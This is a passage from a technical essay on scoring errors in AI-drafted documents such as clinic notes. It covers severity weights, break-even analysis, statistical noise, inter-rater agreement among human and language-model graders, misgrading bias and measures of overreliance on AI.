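Limits work well for deciding whether a document can go out. They are less useful for comparing reviewers, because a note with one missing allergy and a note with five both fail. A limit of zero is also very hard to meet in a large batch. If 1 note in 100 has a harmful error, a random batch of 300 notes has only about a 5% chance of containing none. For a batch, the clinic would need to limit the rate of harmful errors instead. Choosing that rate is also a value judgment, but people may find it easier to discuss than how many typos equal one overdose.

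### Weights from expected cost

Weights can also come from the average loss each grade of error causes. Suppose a clinic estimates that a cosmetic error wastes one minute of readers' time and a functional error takes 30 minutes to sort out. It also estimates that one harmful error in 50 injures someone and that each injury takes 10,000 minutes of extra care, so harmful errors take an average of 200 minutes each. The weights are then 1, 30 and 200. People can use evidence to dispute these numbers, which is harder to do with 1, 5 and 25.

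Weights of this kind include the likelihood of harm, which severity leaves out. This is legitimate as long as the likelihood is counted only once. If a rater lowers the grade of an allergy error because a pharmacist would probably catch it, and then applies a weight that already allows for pharmacists, the rater has discounted the error twice for the same reason.

Cost-based weights are also specific to one workplace. If the clinic hires a second pharmacist and the chance of injury halves, the weight of a harmful error falls from 200 to 100, although the notes are no better. Scores from before and after the change would not be comparable unless the clinic recalculated both with the same weights. The estimate of 10,000 minutes also leaves out the patient's pain, and converting pain into minutes or money requires the value judgment that the method was supposed to avoid.

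### The weight at which the better reviewer changes

Instead of defending one weight, an auditor can report where the conclusion changes. Suppose reviewers A and B check the same batch of drafts. A leaves 10 minor errors and 1 major one, while B leaves 4 minor errors and 2 major ones. With a minor error at 1, the scores depend on the weight of a major error like this:

| Weight of a major error | A's score | B's score | Better reviewer |
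|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | B |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | B |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | Tie |
| 10 | 20 | 24 | A |

The break-even weight comes from dividing the extra minor errors on one side by the extra major errors on the other:

- break-even weight = (10 − 4) ÷ (2 − 1) = 6

A reader who counts a major error as three minor ones should prefer B, and a reader who counts it as twenty should prefer A. Both can use the result without agreeing on a weight. A single published score at weight 5 would have put B slightly ahead without showing that a small increase in the weight would reverse the order.

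The same break-even weight, 6, appears in Ding's data. On one part of a prepared speech, the best program made 5 major and 10 minor errors, and one of the interpreters made 4 major and 16 minor errors. The minor counts are calculated from the published scores. At Ding's weight of 5 for a major error, the program does slightly better, with 35 penalty points to the interpreter's 36. At a weight of 10, the interpreter does better, with 56 points to the program's 60.

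Ding also recalculated the overall results at ratios of 3 to 1 and 10 to 1, and with major errors only. Depending on the weighting and the passage, the best program beat 15 to 22 of the 26 human performances on the prepared speech, but only 3 to 6 on an unscripted interview. The choice of weight therefore affects individual places in the ranking, but not the main finding that the program does much better on prepared speech.

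With three grades, the break-even weight for a harmful error depends on the weight given to a functional one. Suppose reviewer C leaves 20 cosmetic errors, 4 functional and 1 harmful, and reviewer D leaves 10, 3 and 2. If a cosmetic error counts 1, they tie when a harmful error counts 10 more than a functional one. If a functional error counts 5, they tie when a harmful error counts 15, so C is better at the usual harmful weight of 25. If a functional error counts 20, they tie at 30, so D is better at 25. The auditor can plot the break-even weights as a line on a chart, or fix the functional weight and state that choice.

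A break-even weight is only as reliable as the counts behind it. If B had left one more major error, the weight would have dropped from 6 to 3. With counts this small, the auditor should also give a range for the break-even weight, or at least the counts themselves.

### When no weights are needed

If one reviewer leaves fewer errors than the other in at least one grade and no more in any other, that reviewer scores better under any positive weights, so comparing the two doesn't require choosing specific weights.

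This often holds in a slightly weaker form, which assumes only that a more severe error never counts less than a milder one. The test adds up the errors from the most severe grade downwards. Suppose reviewer E leaves 3 cosmetic errors, 2 functional and 1 harmful, and reviewer F leaves 5 cosmetic, 1 functional and none harmful.

| Errors left | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful or functional | 3 | 1 |
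| All | 6 | 6 |

F leaves more cosmetic errors than E but does no worse in any row of this table. In effect, F has the same number of errors as E but milder ones, so it does at least as well under any weights that rise with severity, whether they are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 1,000.

This situation is common in the translation data. Freitag and colleagues published separate scores for major and minor errors for the ten English-to-German versions, which make 45 pairs. In 41 pairs, one version is better on both scores. In three of the other four, the order changes only if a major error has a weight of about 2 or less. The remaining pair, eTranslation and Tencent, has a break-even weight of about 10, but rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from about 6 to 18. A weight of 3 would therefore give the same ranking as a weight of 5.

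The check takes a minute and should come before any argument about weights. But it compares only the errors the auditors found, so a reviewer can look better in every grade by luck.

### How expensive a missed error has to be

A reviewer who checks less carefully saves time but misses more errors, so a clinic that adopts an AI scribe may have to weigh the time saved against the errors missed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the break-even idea to this trade-off. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

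Lijo compares the same kind of task with and without the AI tool, from the moment a worker receives it to the moment someone else can use the result. An independent auditor then checks the finished work from both groups without knowing which is which. A defect is anything the owner of the task would send back, and an escaped defect is one still there when the worker hands the work over. The two measurements give a price:

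- break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks. It saves time overall if dealing with each extra defect takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, on average. A typo clearly takes less than that, but a wrong dose that puts someone in hospital probably takes more.

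Lijo declines to suggest a standard weight for a defect, because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide aren't equally serious. No weight is needed to accept a tool that is faster and lets through no more defects, or to reject one that is slower and lets through more. A tool that is slower but lets through fewer defects is worth having only if preventing those defects is worth more than the extra time. For example, a scribe that adds 6 minutes per note and prevents 2 defects per 100 notes is worth having only if preventing one defect is worth more than 300 minutes.

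Health economists have long used the same calculation, called the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, to decide whether a treatment's benefits justify its price. Lijo credits them with the idea.

The measure records only whether a finished document has a defect, not how severe it is, so three extra typos and three extra overdoses both give 600 minutes. The auditor can fix this by splitting the extra defects by severity. Suppose that two of the three are functional and take an hour each to sort out, and the third is harmful. The functional errors use up 120 of the 1,800 minutes saved, leaving 1,680. The scribe then saves time overall only if the harmful error takes less than 28 hours to sort out, and a single admission for an allergic reaction could easily take longer.

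The result is very sensitive to the number of extra defects, which studies usually measure poorly. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 5 per 100 tasks, the break-even point could be anywhere from 1,800 minutes per defect down to 360. The calculation also adds together different people's minutes. The doctor saves the 18 minutes, while someone else, often the patient, deals with the consequences of the defect.

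### Heavy weights make scores noisy

Giving rare errors a heavy weight has a statistical price. A common model for error counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Its variance, a measure of how much the count fluctuates, equals its mean. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the formulas for a demerit score built from several independent Poisson counts with means λ:

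- mean of the score = sum of w × λ
- variance of the score = sum of w² × λ

A rare but heavily weighted error adds much more to the variance than to the average, because the variance depends on the square of the weight. Suppose an accepted output has on average 1 cosmetic error, 0.1 functional errors and 0.01 harmful ones.

| Grade | Errors per output | Weight | Part of the mean | Part of the variance |
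|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 1 | 1 | 1.00 (57%) | 1.00 (10%) |
| Functional | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 (29%) | 2.50 (26%) |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 25 | 0.25 (14%) | 6.25 (64%) |
| Total | 1.11 | | 1.75 | 9.75 |

Harmful errors account for 14% of the average score but 64% of its variance. An audit of 100 outputs finds one harmful error on average, but it has a 37% chance of finding none and a 26% chance of finding two or more. If the other counts are at their averages, the score is 1.50 with no harmful errors and 2.00 with two, so two equally careful reviewers could get these different scores by chance.

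The auditor therefore needs a larger sample. Estimating the average with a standard error of 10% takes about 90 outputs for a plain count of errors and about 320 for the weighted score. If the weight of a harmful error rises from 25 to 100, the weighted score needs about 1,660 outputs. An auditor who wants to weight harmful errors very heavily has to either check many more outputs or accept a very imprecise measure of the reviewer.

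Real audits are probably noisier than this. Errors tend to cluster, because a scribe that transcribes a drug name wrongly may repeat the error throughout the note, and raters also disagree about grades. Freitag and colleagues estimated that someone would have to rate 951 segments per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to reach an expected rank correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from their full data, even though nearly all their errors had weights of 5 or less. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier work that put the minimum for a reasonably steady score at about 200 sentences, or 3,400 words. Few clinic notes come close to that length, so a weighted score for one note can usefully describe that note but is very weak evidence about the doctor who signed it.

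An auditor could reduce the work by checking for different grades of error in different numbers of outputs. For example, they could check the doses and allergies in 600 notes and read only 60 of those notes closely for typos. Harmful errors cause most of the noise, so checking extra notes for them helps most. The auditor would calculate the rate for each grade separately and then combine the rates using the weights.

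### When an audit finds no harmful errors

Many audits are too small to find any harmful errors, so these errors add nothing to the weighted score, even though their true rate could be high enough to matter. If a share q of all outputs contains a harmful error, the chance that n random outputs contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives about 3 ÷ n, which is the upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

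| Outputs with no harmful error | Highest plausible share with one | What harmful errors could add to the average score at weight 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.75 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.025 |

The last column assumes one harmful error in each affected output. An auditor who finds no harmful errors in 100 notes, and measures a score of 1.50 from cosmetic and functional errors, can't rule out a true score of 2.25. It is better to report "no harmful errors in 100 notes, so up to 3% may have one" than 1.50.

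A clinic can also use the rule to work out how much evidence it needs before it stops checking drafts. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, the clinic would have to check 352 drafts in a row, all for the same kind of task, and find no defects. If it updated its scribe, it would have reason to start counting again.

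This assumes the auditor notices every harmful error. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, 100 apparently clean notes are compatible with a rate of up to 5%, not 3%. The real limit could be higher still for omissions, which AI judges in particular tend to miss.

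## Whether raters agree on severity

A weighted score depends on raters grading the severity of errors correctly. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, a rater who calls a functional error harmful makes it count five times as much. Competent raters often disagree about severity. The amount of disagreement reported depends on what they are grading and how researchers measure agreement, and its effect on the score depends on the weights.

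### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two raters independently grade the same 100 errors as cosmetic, functional or harmful. *Percent agreement* is the share of errors that they grade the same. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. If each rater picks 60 errors at random to call cosmetic, 30 to call functional and 10 to call harmful, they will still agree on about 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of them.

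*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 90 of the 100 errors, kappa is (0.90 − 0.46) ÷ 0.54 = 0.81. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, whether the raters are one grade apart or two. *Weighted kappa* penalises larger gaps more. With linear weights, a gap of two grades counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. These weights are separate from the weights in a severity score.

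*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and can penalise larger gaps between ratings more. In *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) give Krippendorff's advice to rely on data with an alpha above 0.80, treat values between 0.667 and 0.80 as tentative, and regard anything lower as unreliable.

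The table compares two invented batches of 100 errors. In both, the raters agree on 90 errors and are one grade apart on the other 10.

| | Mixed batch | Mild batch |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each rater calls cosmetic, functional and harmful | 60, 30 and 10 | 92, 6 and 2 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 46% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.85 | 0.46 |
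| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Alpha, with squared gaps | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Kappa is low for the mild batch because nearly all the errors are cosmetic. Two raters who called almost everything cosmetic without looking would agree 85% of the time. These raters could exceed that by at most 15 percentage points, and they exceeded it by five. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha can be misleadingly low in such cases and reports percent agreement alongside them.

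However, the low kappa also reflects a real weakness. In the mild batch, the raters agreed that 88 errors were cosmetic. For each of the other 12, at least one rater chose a more severe grade, and the raters gave the same grade to only 2 of them. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, those 12 errors carry about half the weight in the batch, so a severity-weighted score depends heavily on errors that the raters mostly disagreed about.

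Agreement statistics also differ widely on real ratings. In *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), two physicians graded 100 AI answers to medical questions from 0 to 4 by how much harm each answer's omissions could do. The physicians gave the same grade to 69% of the answers and were within one grade on 98%. Plain kappa was 0.33, linear-weighted kappa 0.58 and quadratic-weighted kappa 0.79. Gringras attributes the low plain kappa to most of the grades being 0 or 1. Agreement on the same 100 answers can look poor or good depending on the kind of kappa, so a study should say which kind it reports.

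### Agreeing that there is an error

Raters can disagree about whether something is an error before they grade its severity. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* reports an alpha of 0.64 among three raters for agreement on identifying errors, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. This alpha does not measure agreement on severity.

Some of the errors in that study were subtle. One psychiatrist had written "No suicidality", and the AI system changed this to say that the patient did not express any suicidal thoughts. To a psychiatrist, the original phrase also covers intentions and behaviour, which the new version leaves out. A rater who reads the two phrases as equivalent finds no error to grade. The raters settled their differences by discussion.

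AI reviewers can also have difficulty agreeing. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, two models tried to refute each candidate error, and they reached the same verdict on 86.2% of the candidates. But both models rejected most candidates, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.44.

Agreement was much higher when O'Kane and colleagues tested speech-to-text systems. Their two reviewers had a kappa of 0.92 on whether an error was clinically significant, and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.81 across five categories of error. Percent agreement was about 96% in both cases. Agreement was higher partly because the task was easier. The reviewers compared each transcript with a text that someone had read aloud, so they rarely had to wonder whether a word was wrong. These figures don't cover the four levels of potential harm that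 the researchers assigned to the significant errors.

It is also unclear which items the kappa of 0.92 describes. The study found about 23,000 errors, of which 849 were clinically significant. If the reviewers had rated all 23,000, 96.6% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.52, because significant errors were rare. A kappa of 0.92 with 96.6% agreement would require roughly a third or more of the rated items to be significant. The reviewers therefore probably compared a narrower set of items or counted in a different unit.

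Two raters' weighted scores differ more when one overlooks an error than when they grade it differently. A harmful error counts 25, or 5 if it is graded as functional, but 0 if it is not recorded. A study that calculates agreement only on the errors both raters found leaves out the overlooked ones and makes the grading look more reliable than it is.

### Agreeing on the grade

Different users often report the same bug in a bug tracker, and each chooses a severity label, so duplicate reports can be used to test whether raters agree. Tian and colleagues examined duplicate reports from three software projects, leaving out those with the default label, "normal".

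| Project | Duplicate reports whose labels conflicted | Alpha between people | Alpha between a program and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 122 of 422 (28.9%) | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mozilla | 539 of 1,471 (36.6%) | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Eclipse | 2,524 of 4,965 (50.8%) | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The study's headline figure of 51% comes from Eclipse, which has the most conflicting reports of the three projects. Only Mozilla's alpha reaches the minimum for tentative use. OpenOffice has the fewest conflicting reports but also the lowest alpha, which is possible because alpha accounts for chance agreement and for how far apart the labels are.

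Reports of slightly different problems could legitimately receive different severity labels, so Tian and colleagues checked 437 groups of conflicting reports by hand. In 95% of the groups, the reports described the same problem. In a few cases, one person had reported the same bug twice with different labels. The people who filed these reports were not trained raters working from a shared rubric, so careful graders could probably agree at least as often as they did.

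The last column of the table shows how well the best of four automatic classifiers matched the human labels. The "77-86 % agreement" reported in the paper's abstract is a ratio, the classifier's alpha divided by the human raters' alpha, so a classifier can score well partly because the raters disagree so much. Inconsistent labels also made the classifiers worse. When the researchers replaced 20% of the consistent training reports with inconsistent ones, every classifier's alpha on clean data fell below 0.667.

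Translation researchers have designed their methods with this kind of disagreement in mind, which is partly why Freitag and colleagues left out the critical grade. Asking for one overall score instead of graded errors doesn't necessarily help. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice on a nine-item quality scale, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.07, so the scores depended more on the rater than on the note.

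### Three blinded gradings of one audit

Fox and colleagues tested their severity grades in three small exercises. AI models had assigned the grades using a written rubric. It defined critical errors as those that could change care or endanger the patient, supporting errors as those that make the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral errors as those with no plausible consequence. Clinicians then used the same rubric to grade samples without seeing the models' grades.

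| Clinician | Sample | Same grade as the models | Different grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician on the team | 20 facts missing from test notes | 14 | 4 lower, 2 higher |
| Physician on the team | 20 findings from the audit | 16 | 4 higher |
| Clinician from outside the study | 12 other findings from the audit | 9 | 3 lower |

For the missing facts, linear-weighted kappa was 0.63, but the sample was so small that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.86. The clinicians were never more than one grade away from the models. This is encouraging for the missing facts, because the researchers chose them to cover all three grades. It means less for the audit findings, because the models had graded almost none of them peripheral, so two-grade disagreements were unlikely anyway.

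On the audit findings, the team's physician graded more severely than the models whenever they differed, and the outside clinician always graded more leniently. Fox and colleagues conclude that the rubric has not been shown to make grades too high or too low, and that the disagreement is between the raters. That seems reasonable, but it rests on only seven disagreements. The two clinicians also graded different findings, so nobody knows how they would have graded the same ones. The team's physician wrote the rubric, which probably made close agreement more likely.

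Changing a finding's severity by one grade can change a weighted score substantially. All seven disagreements were between critical and supporting, a difference of 20 points each if those grades count 25 and 5. The average finding in the audit weighs about 20. If the samples were typical of the audit, the physician's regrading would raise the total for those 20 findings by about 20%, and the outside clinician's would lower the total for the other 12 by about 24%.

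### Language models as graders

A model can grade thousands of errors in an afternoon, which makes it an attractive replacement for a panel of physicians, but different models may not give the same grades. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites work by Nasser that found an alpha of only 0.042 between model judges, although each judge was consistent with itself. This figure is for judges' absolute scores in general, not grades for errors in documents, so it is a reason to suspect that models disagree about severity rather than a good estimate of how much.

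Models sometimes agree better than that. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 between judges and cites a survey in which people evaluating computer-generated text on subjective tasks had kappas of 0.3 to 0.6.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five models score 2,849 AI answers to medical exam and research questions. Each model rated seven kinds of harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma3-27B, the strictest, gave an average score of 0.158, more than twice the 0.072 from Ministral-14B, the most lenient. Yet these two models' scores had the highest correlation of any pair (0.53). The two models tended to agree on which answers were worse but not on how bad the answers were. Ministral had also written the answers, which may have made it more lenient.

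The models also used the scale differently. Almost all of OLMo-32B's scores fell on three values, while Nemotron-30B used 28. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, scored factual errors at 40% of the jury's average but psychological and economic harm at about 150%. Changing the model would therefore change which problems count as severe, as well as how severe they are rated.

Comparing alpha with a rank correlation helps separate these problems. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems in German public services, points out that judges who use different scales but rank the answers in the same order would have a low alpha and a high rank correlation. An auditor could correct for that by adjusting each judge's scale. For the measures with weak agreement in the benchmark's data, the rank correlations were about as low as the alphas, so the judges disagreed about the order too.

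#### A rubric that made everyone lenient

Gringras gives the clearest example of two models grading very differently. The study used 60 medical questions designed to get an AI system to withhold something the person needs. In one, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, can't get an appointment for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, graded the harm from omissions with a written rubric, while Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, graded it with a physician's checklist of essential advice.

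Claude and Gemini both graded 767 answers and gave the same grade to only 29.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.014. Claude's grades were 0.91 points higher on average. Claude found at least some harm in 551 answers, and Gemini gave 477 of those a 0.

Gringras attributes Gemini's lenient grades to its rubric, which doesn't allow a grade above 1 for a refusal that refers the person to help they can actually get. A better grader using the same rubric would therefore have been lenient too. Claude's checklist had no such rule. When two physicians graded 100 answers with Gemini's rubric, their linear-weighted kappas with Gemini were 0.57 and 0.75, compared with 0.58 between the physicians themselves, which suggests that Gemini hadn't simply failed to detect the harm.

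This doesn't establish that Claude's higher grades were right. One of the two physicians was Gringras, who wrote the questions and the rubric. Only seven answers have grades from both the physicians and Claude's checklist, and on those Claude averaged 1.43, while the physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00.

The rubric also doesn't explain the whole gap. When other models used Gemini 3 Flash's rubric on samples of about 350 answers, Claude still graded 0.50 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded 0.31 higher. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer as Gemini 3 Flash, gave almost the same average as Flash. A hospital that switched to another company's model between two audits could mistake stricter grading for a decline in the quality of its notes.

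Which AI system looked worst also depended on the grader. The study's main measure was how much more harm a system's omissions did when a patient asked than when a doctor asked about the same case. When Claude graded, its own answers showed the largest gap, at 0.65 points. When Gemini graded, Claude's gap was only 0.06, and Meta's Llama 4 had the largest, at 0.83. The two graders scored different sets of answers, which may account for some of the difference.

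#### Consistency is not accuracy

Running the same model twice is a poor check on its grades, because it can make the same mistake both times. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose repeated verdicts had an alpha above 0.95 but were severely biased by the order of the answers. Similarly, a model could wrongly grade a missing allergy as cosmetic on every run.

### How misgrading changes a score

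Suppose a batch of accepted outputs contains 90 minor errors and 10 major ones. A rater grades 10% of the minor errors as major and 20% of the major ones as minor. The rater seems quite good, with 89 of the 100 grades correct and a kappa of 0.53 against the true grades.

But 10% of 90 is 9, and 20% of 10 is only 2. The rater therefore records 83 minor errors and 17 major ones, and fewer than half of those 17 are really major. With a minor error at 1, the effect on the score is:

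| Weight of a major error | Correct score | Recorded score | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 5 | 140 | 168 | 20% |
| 25 | 340 | 508 | 49% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 1,783 | 64% |

At higher weights, the excess approaches 70%, because the rater records 17 major errors instead of 10. The score is too high even though the rater is twice as likely to downgrade a major error as to upgrade a minor one. There are nine times as many minor errors, so upgrading even a small share of them adds many false major errors. The two kinds of mistake would cancel out only if the rater upgraded about 2.2% of the minor errors.

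Misgrading makes comparisons between reviewers unsafe because it brings the two weights closer together, rather than raising every reviewer's score by the same percentage. When raters grade 10% of minor errors as major and 20% of major errors as minor, with a major weight of 25, a truly minor error adds 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4 points on average, and a truly major one adds 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 1 = 20.2. A major error therefore counts about 6 times as much as a minor one, not 25 times. Raising the major weight to 100 increases the ratio only to about 7, and with these error rates it can never exceed 8.

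Misgrading can reverse a ranking. Suppose reviewer G leaves 20 minor errors and 2 major ones, and reviewer H leaves 5 and 3. At a weight of 25, the correct scores are 70 for G and 80 for H, so G is better. After misgrading, the expected scores are about 108 and 78, and H looks much better. The break-even weight for these two reviewers is 15. The auditor's weight was above that, but the rater's mistakes lowered the effective ratio to 6, which is below it.

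The comparison is even less predictable if different people grade different reviewers' work. A strict rater for G and a lenient one for H would add a difference that neither reviewer caused. An auditor can largely avoid this by giving every rater a mix of outputs from all the reviewers, with the reviewers' names removed.

### What improves the grades

A written rubric can settle questions that would otherwise divide raters, such as whether to grade an error by its most likely consequence or its worst plausible one. But raters who share a rubric also share its mistakes, as the leniency in Gringras's study shows. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five model judges. Clarifying the rubrics made the judges agree more with one another but no more with people. A clinic should therefore test a new rubric against the grades of clinicians who didn't write it.

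Merging severity grades usually raises agreement, partly because raters have fewer ways to disagree. If the raters of the mild batch had combined functional and harmful errors into one grade, their agreement would have risen from 90% to 92% and kappa from 0.33 to 0.46. Their judgement would be no better, and the score could no longer distinguish a wrong clinic address from a lethal dose. Merging two grades makes sense when raters can't reliably tell them apart and the decision doesn't depend on the difference. Merging the harmful grade with any other is rarely worthwhile.

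Raters could instead be asked which of two errors is more serious, since the two jurors who disagreed about how bad the answers were tended to agree on which were worse. Translation raters did agree more when they used the side-by-side method that Zouhar and colleagues tested. But those raters gave overall scores to translations, so this is only indirect evidence about rating the severity of errors in a clinic note.

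Comparing every pair among 100 errors would take 4,950 judgements. Raters can make fewer comparisons by agreeing on a few reference errors for each grade and judging whether a new error is more or less severe than those. Comparisons only put errors in order, so someone still has to decide where in that order the harmful grade begins and how much weight it should carry.

When raters disagree, a third person or a discussion can settle the grade. O'Kane and colleagues used a third reviewer. Adjudication gives each error a single grade but can hide how uncertain that grade was, so a study should report how well the raters agreed before adjudication.

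The rule for settling disputes can also bias the score. In their blinded grading, Fox and colleagues had two models grade each missing fact and used the lower grade when the models disagreed. If two raters split between functional and harmful on 10 errors, taking the lower grade each time adds 50 points to the score, and taking the higher one adds 250.

Having a second rater check only the errors recorded as major can turn an overestimate of severity into an underestimate. In the batch of 90 minor and 10 major errors, suppose a second rater, as accurate as the first, checks only the 17 errors recorded as major, and an error stays major only if both agree. About 7 will remain. With a weight of 25 for major errors, the score goes from 49% too high to 19% too low, because the second rater removes most of the false major errors but can't restore the major errors that the first rater recorded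 as minor.

If three raters grade every error in the same batch and the auditor averages their weights, the expected score is still 508 instead of the correct 340. Averaging makes the score vary less from one set of raters to the next, but it doesn't reduce the bias. If the auditor instead uses the majority grade for each error, the chance of a wrong upgrade falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance of a wrong downgrade from 20% to 10.4%. The expected score is then about 376, or 10% too high.

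This improvement assumes the raters make their mistakes independently. But ambiguous errors tend to mislead several people at once, and models from the same developer may share a bias, as the two Gemini models' grades suggest. *The Coin Flip Judge?* similarly notes that combining an AI judge's repeated runs reduces random variation, but that systematic bias has to be corrected separately.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa take the median of their five jurors' scores, so one or two extreme jurors can't decide the result. The median doesn't help when three of the five make the same mistake.

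A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) combined four AI judges of coding attempts. On a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the panel scored 0.87. Its members averaged 0.80, but the best scored 0.92 alone. A panel is the safer choice unless an auditor has good evidence that one rater is more accurate than the others, in which case using that rater alone may be better.

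**Correcting for known mistakes.** An auditor who knows how often a rater misgrades errors can adjust the totals without regrading everything. A small panel grades a random sample carefully, and the auditor compares its grades with the rater's to estimate the two error rates. Then:

- true share of major errors = (recorded share − upgrade rate) ÷ (1 − upgrade rate − downgrade rate)

For the batch above, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.10, which is correct, but the adjustment is sensitive to the upgrade rate. If the sample gave a rate of 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would be about 7 major errors instead of 10, and the score at a weight of 25 would be 19% too low. The sample therefore needs plenty of both minor and major errors, even though the auditor cares about the major ones.

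## Measuring overreliance with severity weights

The *weighted survival share* compares an accepted output with the draft it came from:

- weighted survival share = weight of the draft errors that remain ÷ weight of all the errors in the draft

The errors in the arthritis patient's draft total 55 points at weights of 1, 5 and 25. The only error that remained in the accepted draft was the missing penicillin allergy, worth 25 points, so 45% of the errors remained by weight, compared with 33% by count.

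Weighting errors by severity can reverse a comparison between two reviewers. Suppose a long draft has 16 cosmetic errors, 3 functional ones and 1 harmful one, and two doctors each review a copy. Reviewer X fixes 12 of the cosmetic errors and nothing else, leaving 8 errors. Reviewer Y fixes the functional and harmful errors and leaves all 16 cosmetic ones. X does better on an unweighted count, but Y does better if functional and harmful errors carry enough weight.

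| | In the draft | Left by X | Left by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Functional | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total errors | 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| Total weight | 56 | 44 (79%) | 16 (29%) |

X let through half as many errors as Y, but their total weight was almost three times as high. If a cosmetic error counts as 1, Y does better whenever X's three functional errors and one harmful error together weigh more than 12. They weigh 40 here, but would weigh only 9 on a scale of 1, 2 and 3, and X would then do better.

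The auditor should add up the weights across a batch of drafts before dividing. Averaging each draft's share instead would give a draft whose only error is a surviving typo as much influence as one with a surviving overdose, and a draft with no errors has no share to average.

### Survival share and load

The *weighted load* is the severity-weighted score per accepted output, so it includes any errors the reviewer added. The signed arthritis note has a load of 26, including one point for the doctor's own typo.

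The load depends on both the reviewer's care and the quality of the draft. Suppose each draft given to reviewer P has 100 points of errors and P leaves 30, while each draft given to reviewer Q has 20 points and Q leaves 10. Q's notes are safer to use, but P removed 70% of the weight and Q only half. A hospital needs the load to know how safe its records are, but the share is more useful for finding out who reviews carefully.

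However, the share depends on the kinds of errors in the drafts as well as on the reviewer's care. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful errors and 10% of typos will have a low share on drafts with harmful errors and a high one on drafts with only typos. Giving reviewers the same drafts or reporting the share separately for each severity grade avoids this problem.

The share can also rise when drafts improve, even if the reviewer behaves sensibly. Lijo models checking as a search with diminishing returns. A draft has at most one defect that matters. Finding it takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes. The table applies Lijo's formulas to a reviewer who knows how often drafts are defective and minimises the total time lost.

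| Drafts with a defect | Minutes of checking | Accepted outputs with a defect | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 3% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 8% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 100% |

As the drafts improve, this reviewer checks less and the accepted outputs stay about as good as before. An auditor who saw only that the share rose from 3% to 42% might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become complacent. The exact pattern depends on how the search works, and Lijo has not tested it on people, but it is a good reason to report the load next to the share.

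### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in how researchers usually define overreliance. When people using an AI system do worse than the system alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

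They propose measuring reliance by the losses it causes. They define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The person overrelies if she follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

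They then split the person's losses in two:

- *Reliance loss* is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- *Discrimination loss* is whatever the person loses beyond that, by following the AI in the wrong cases.

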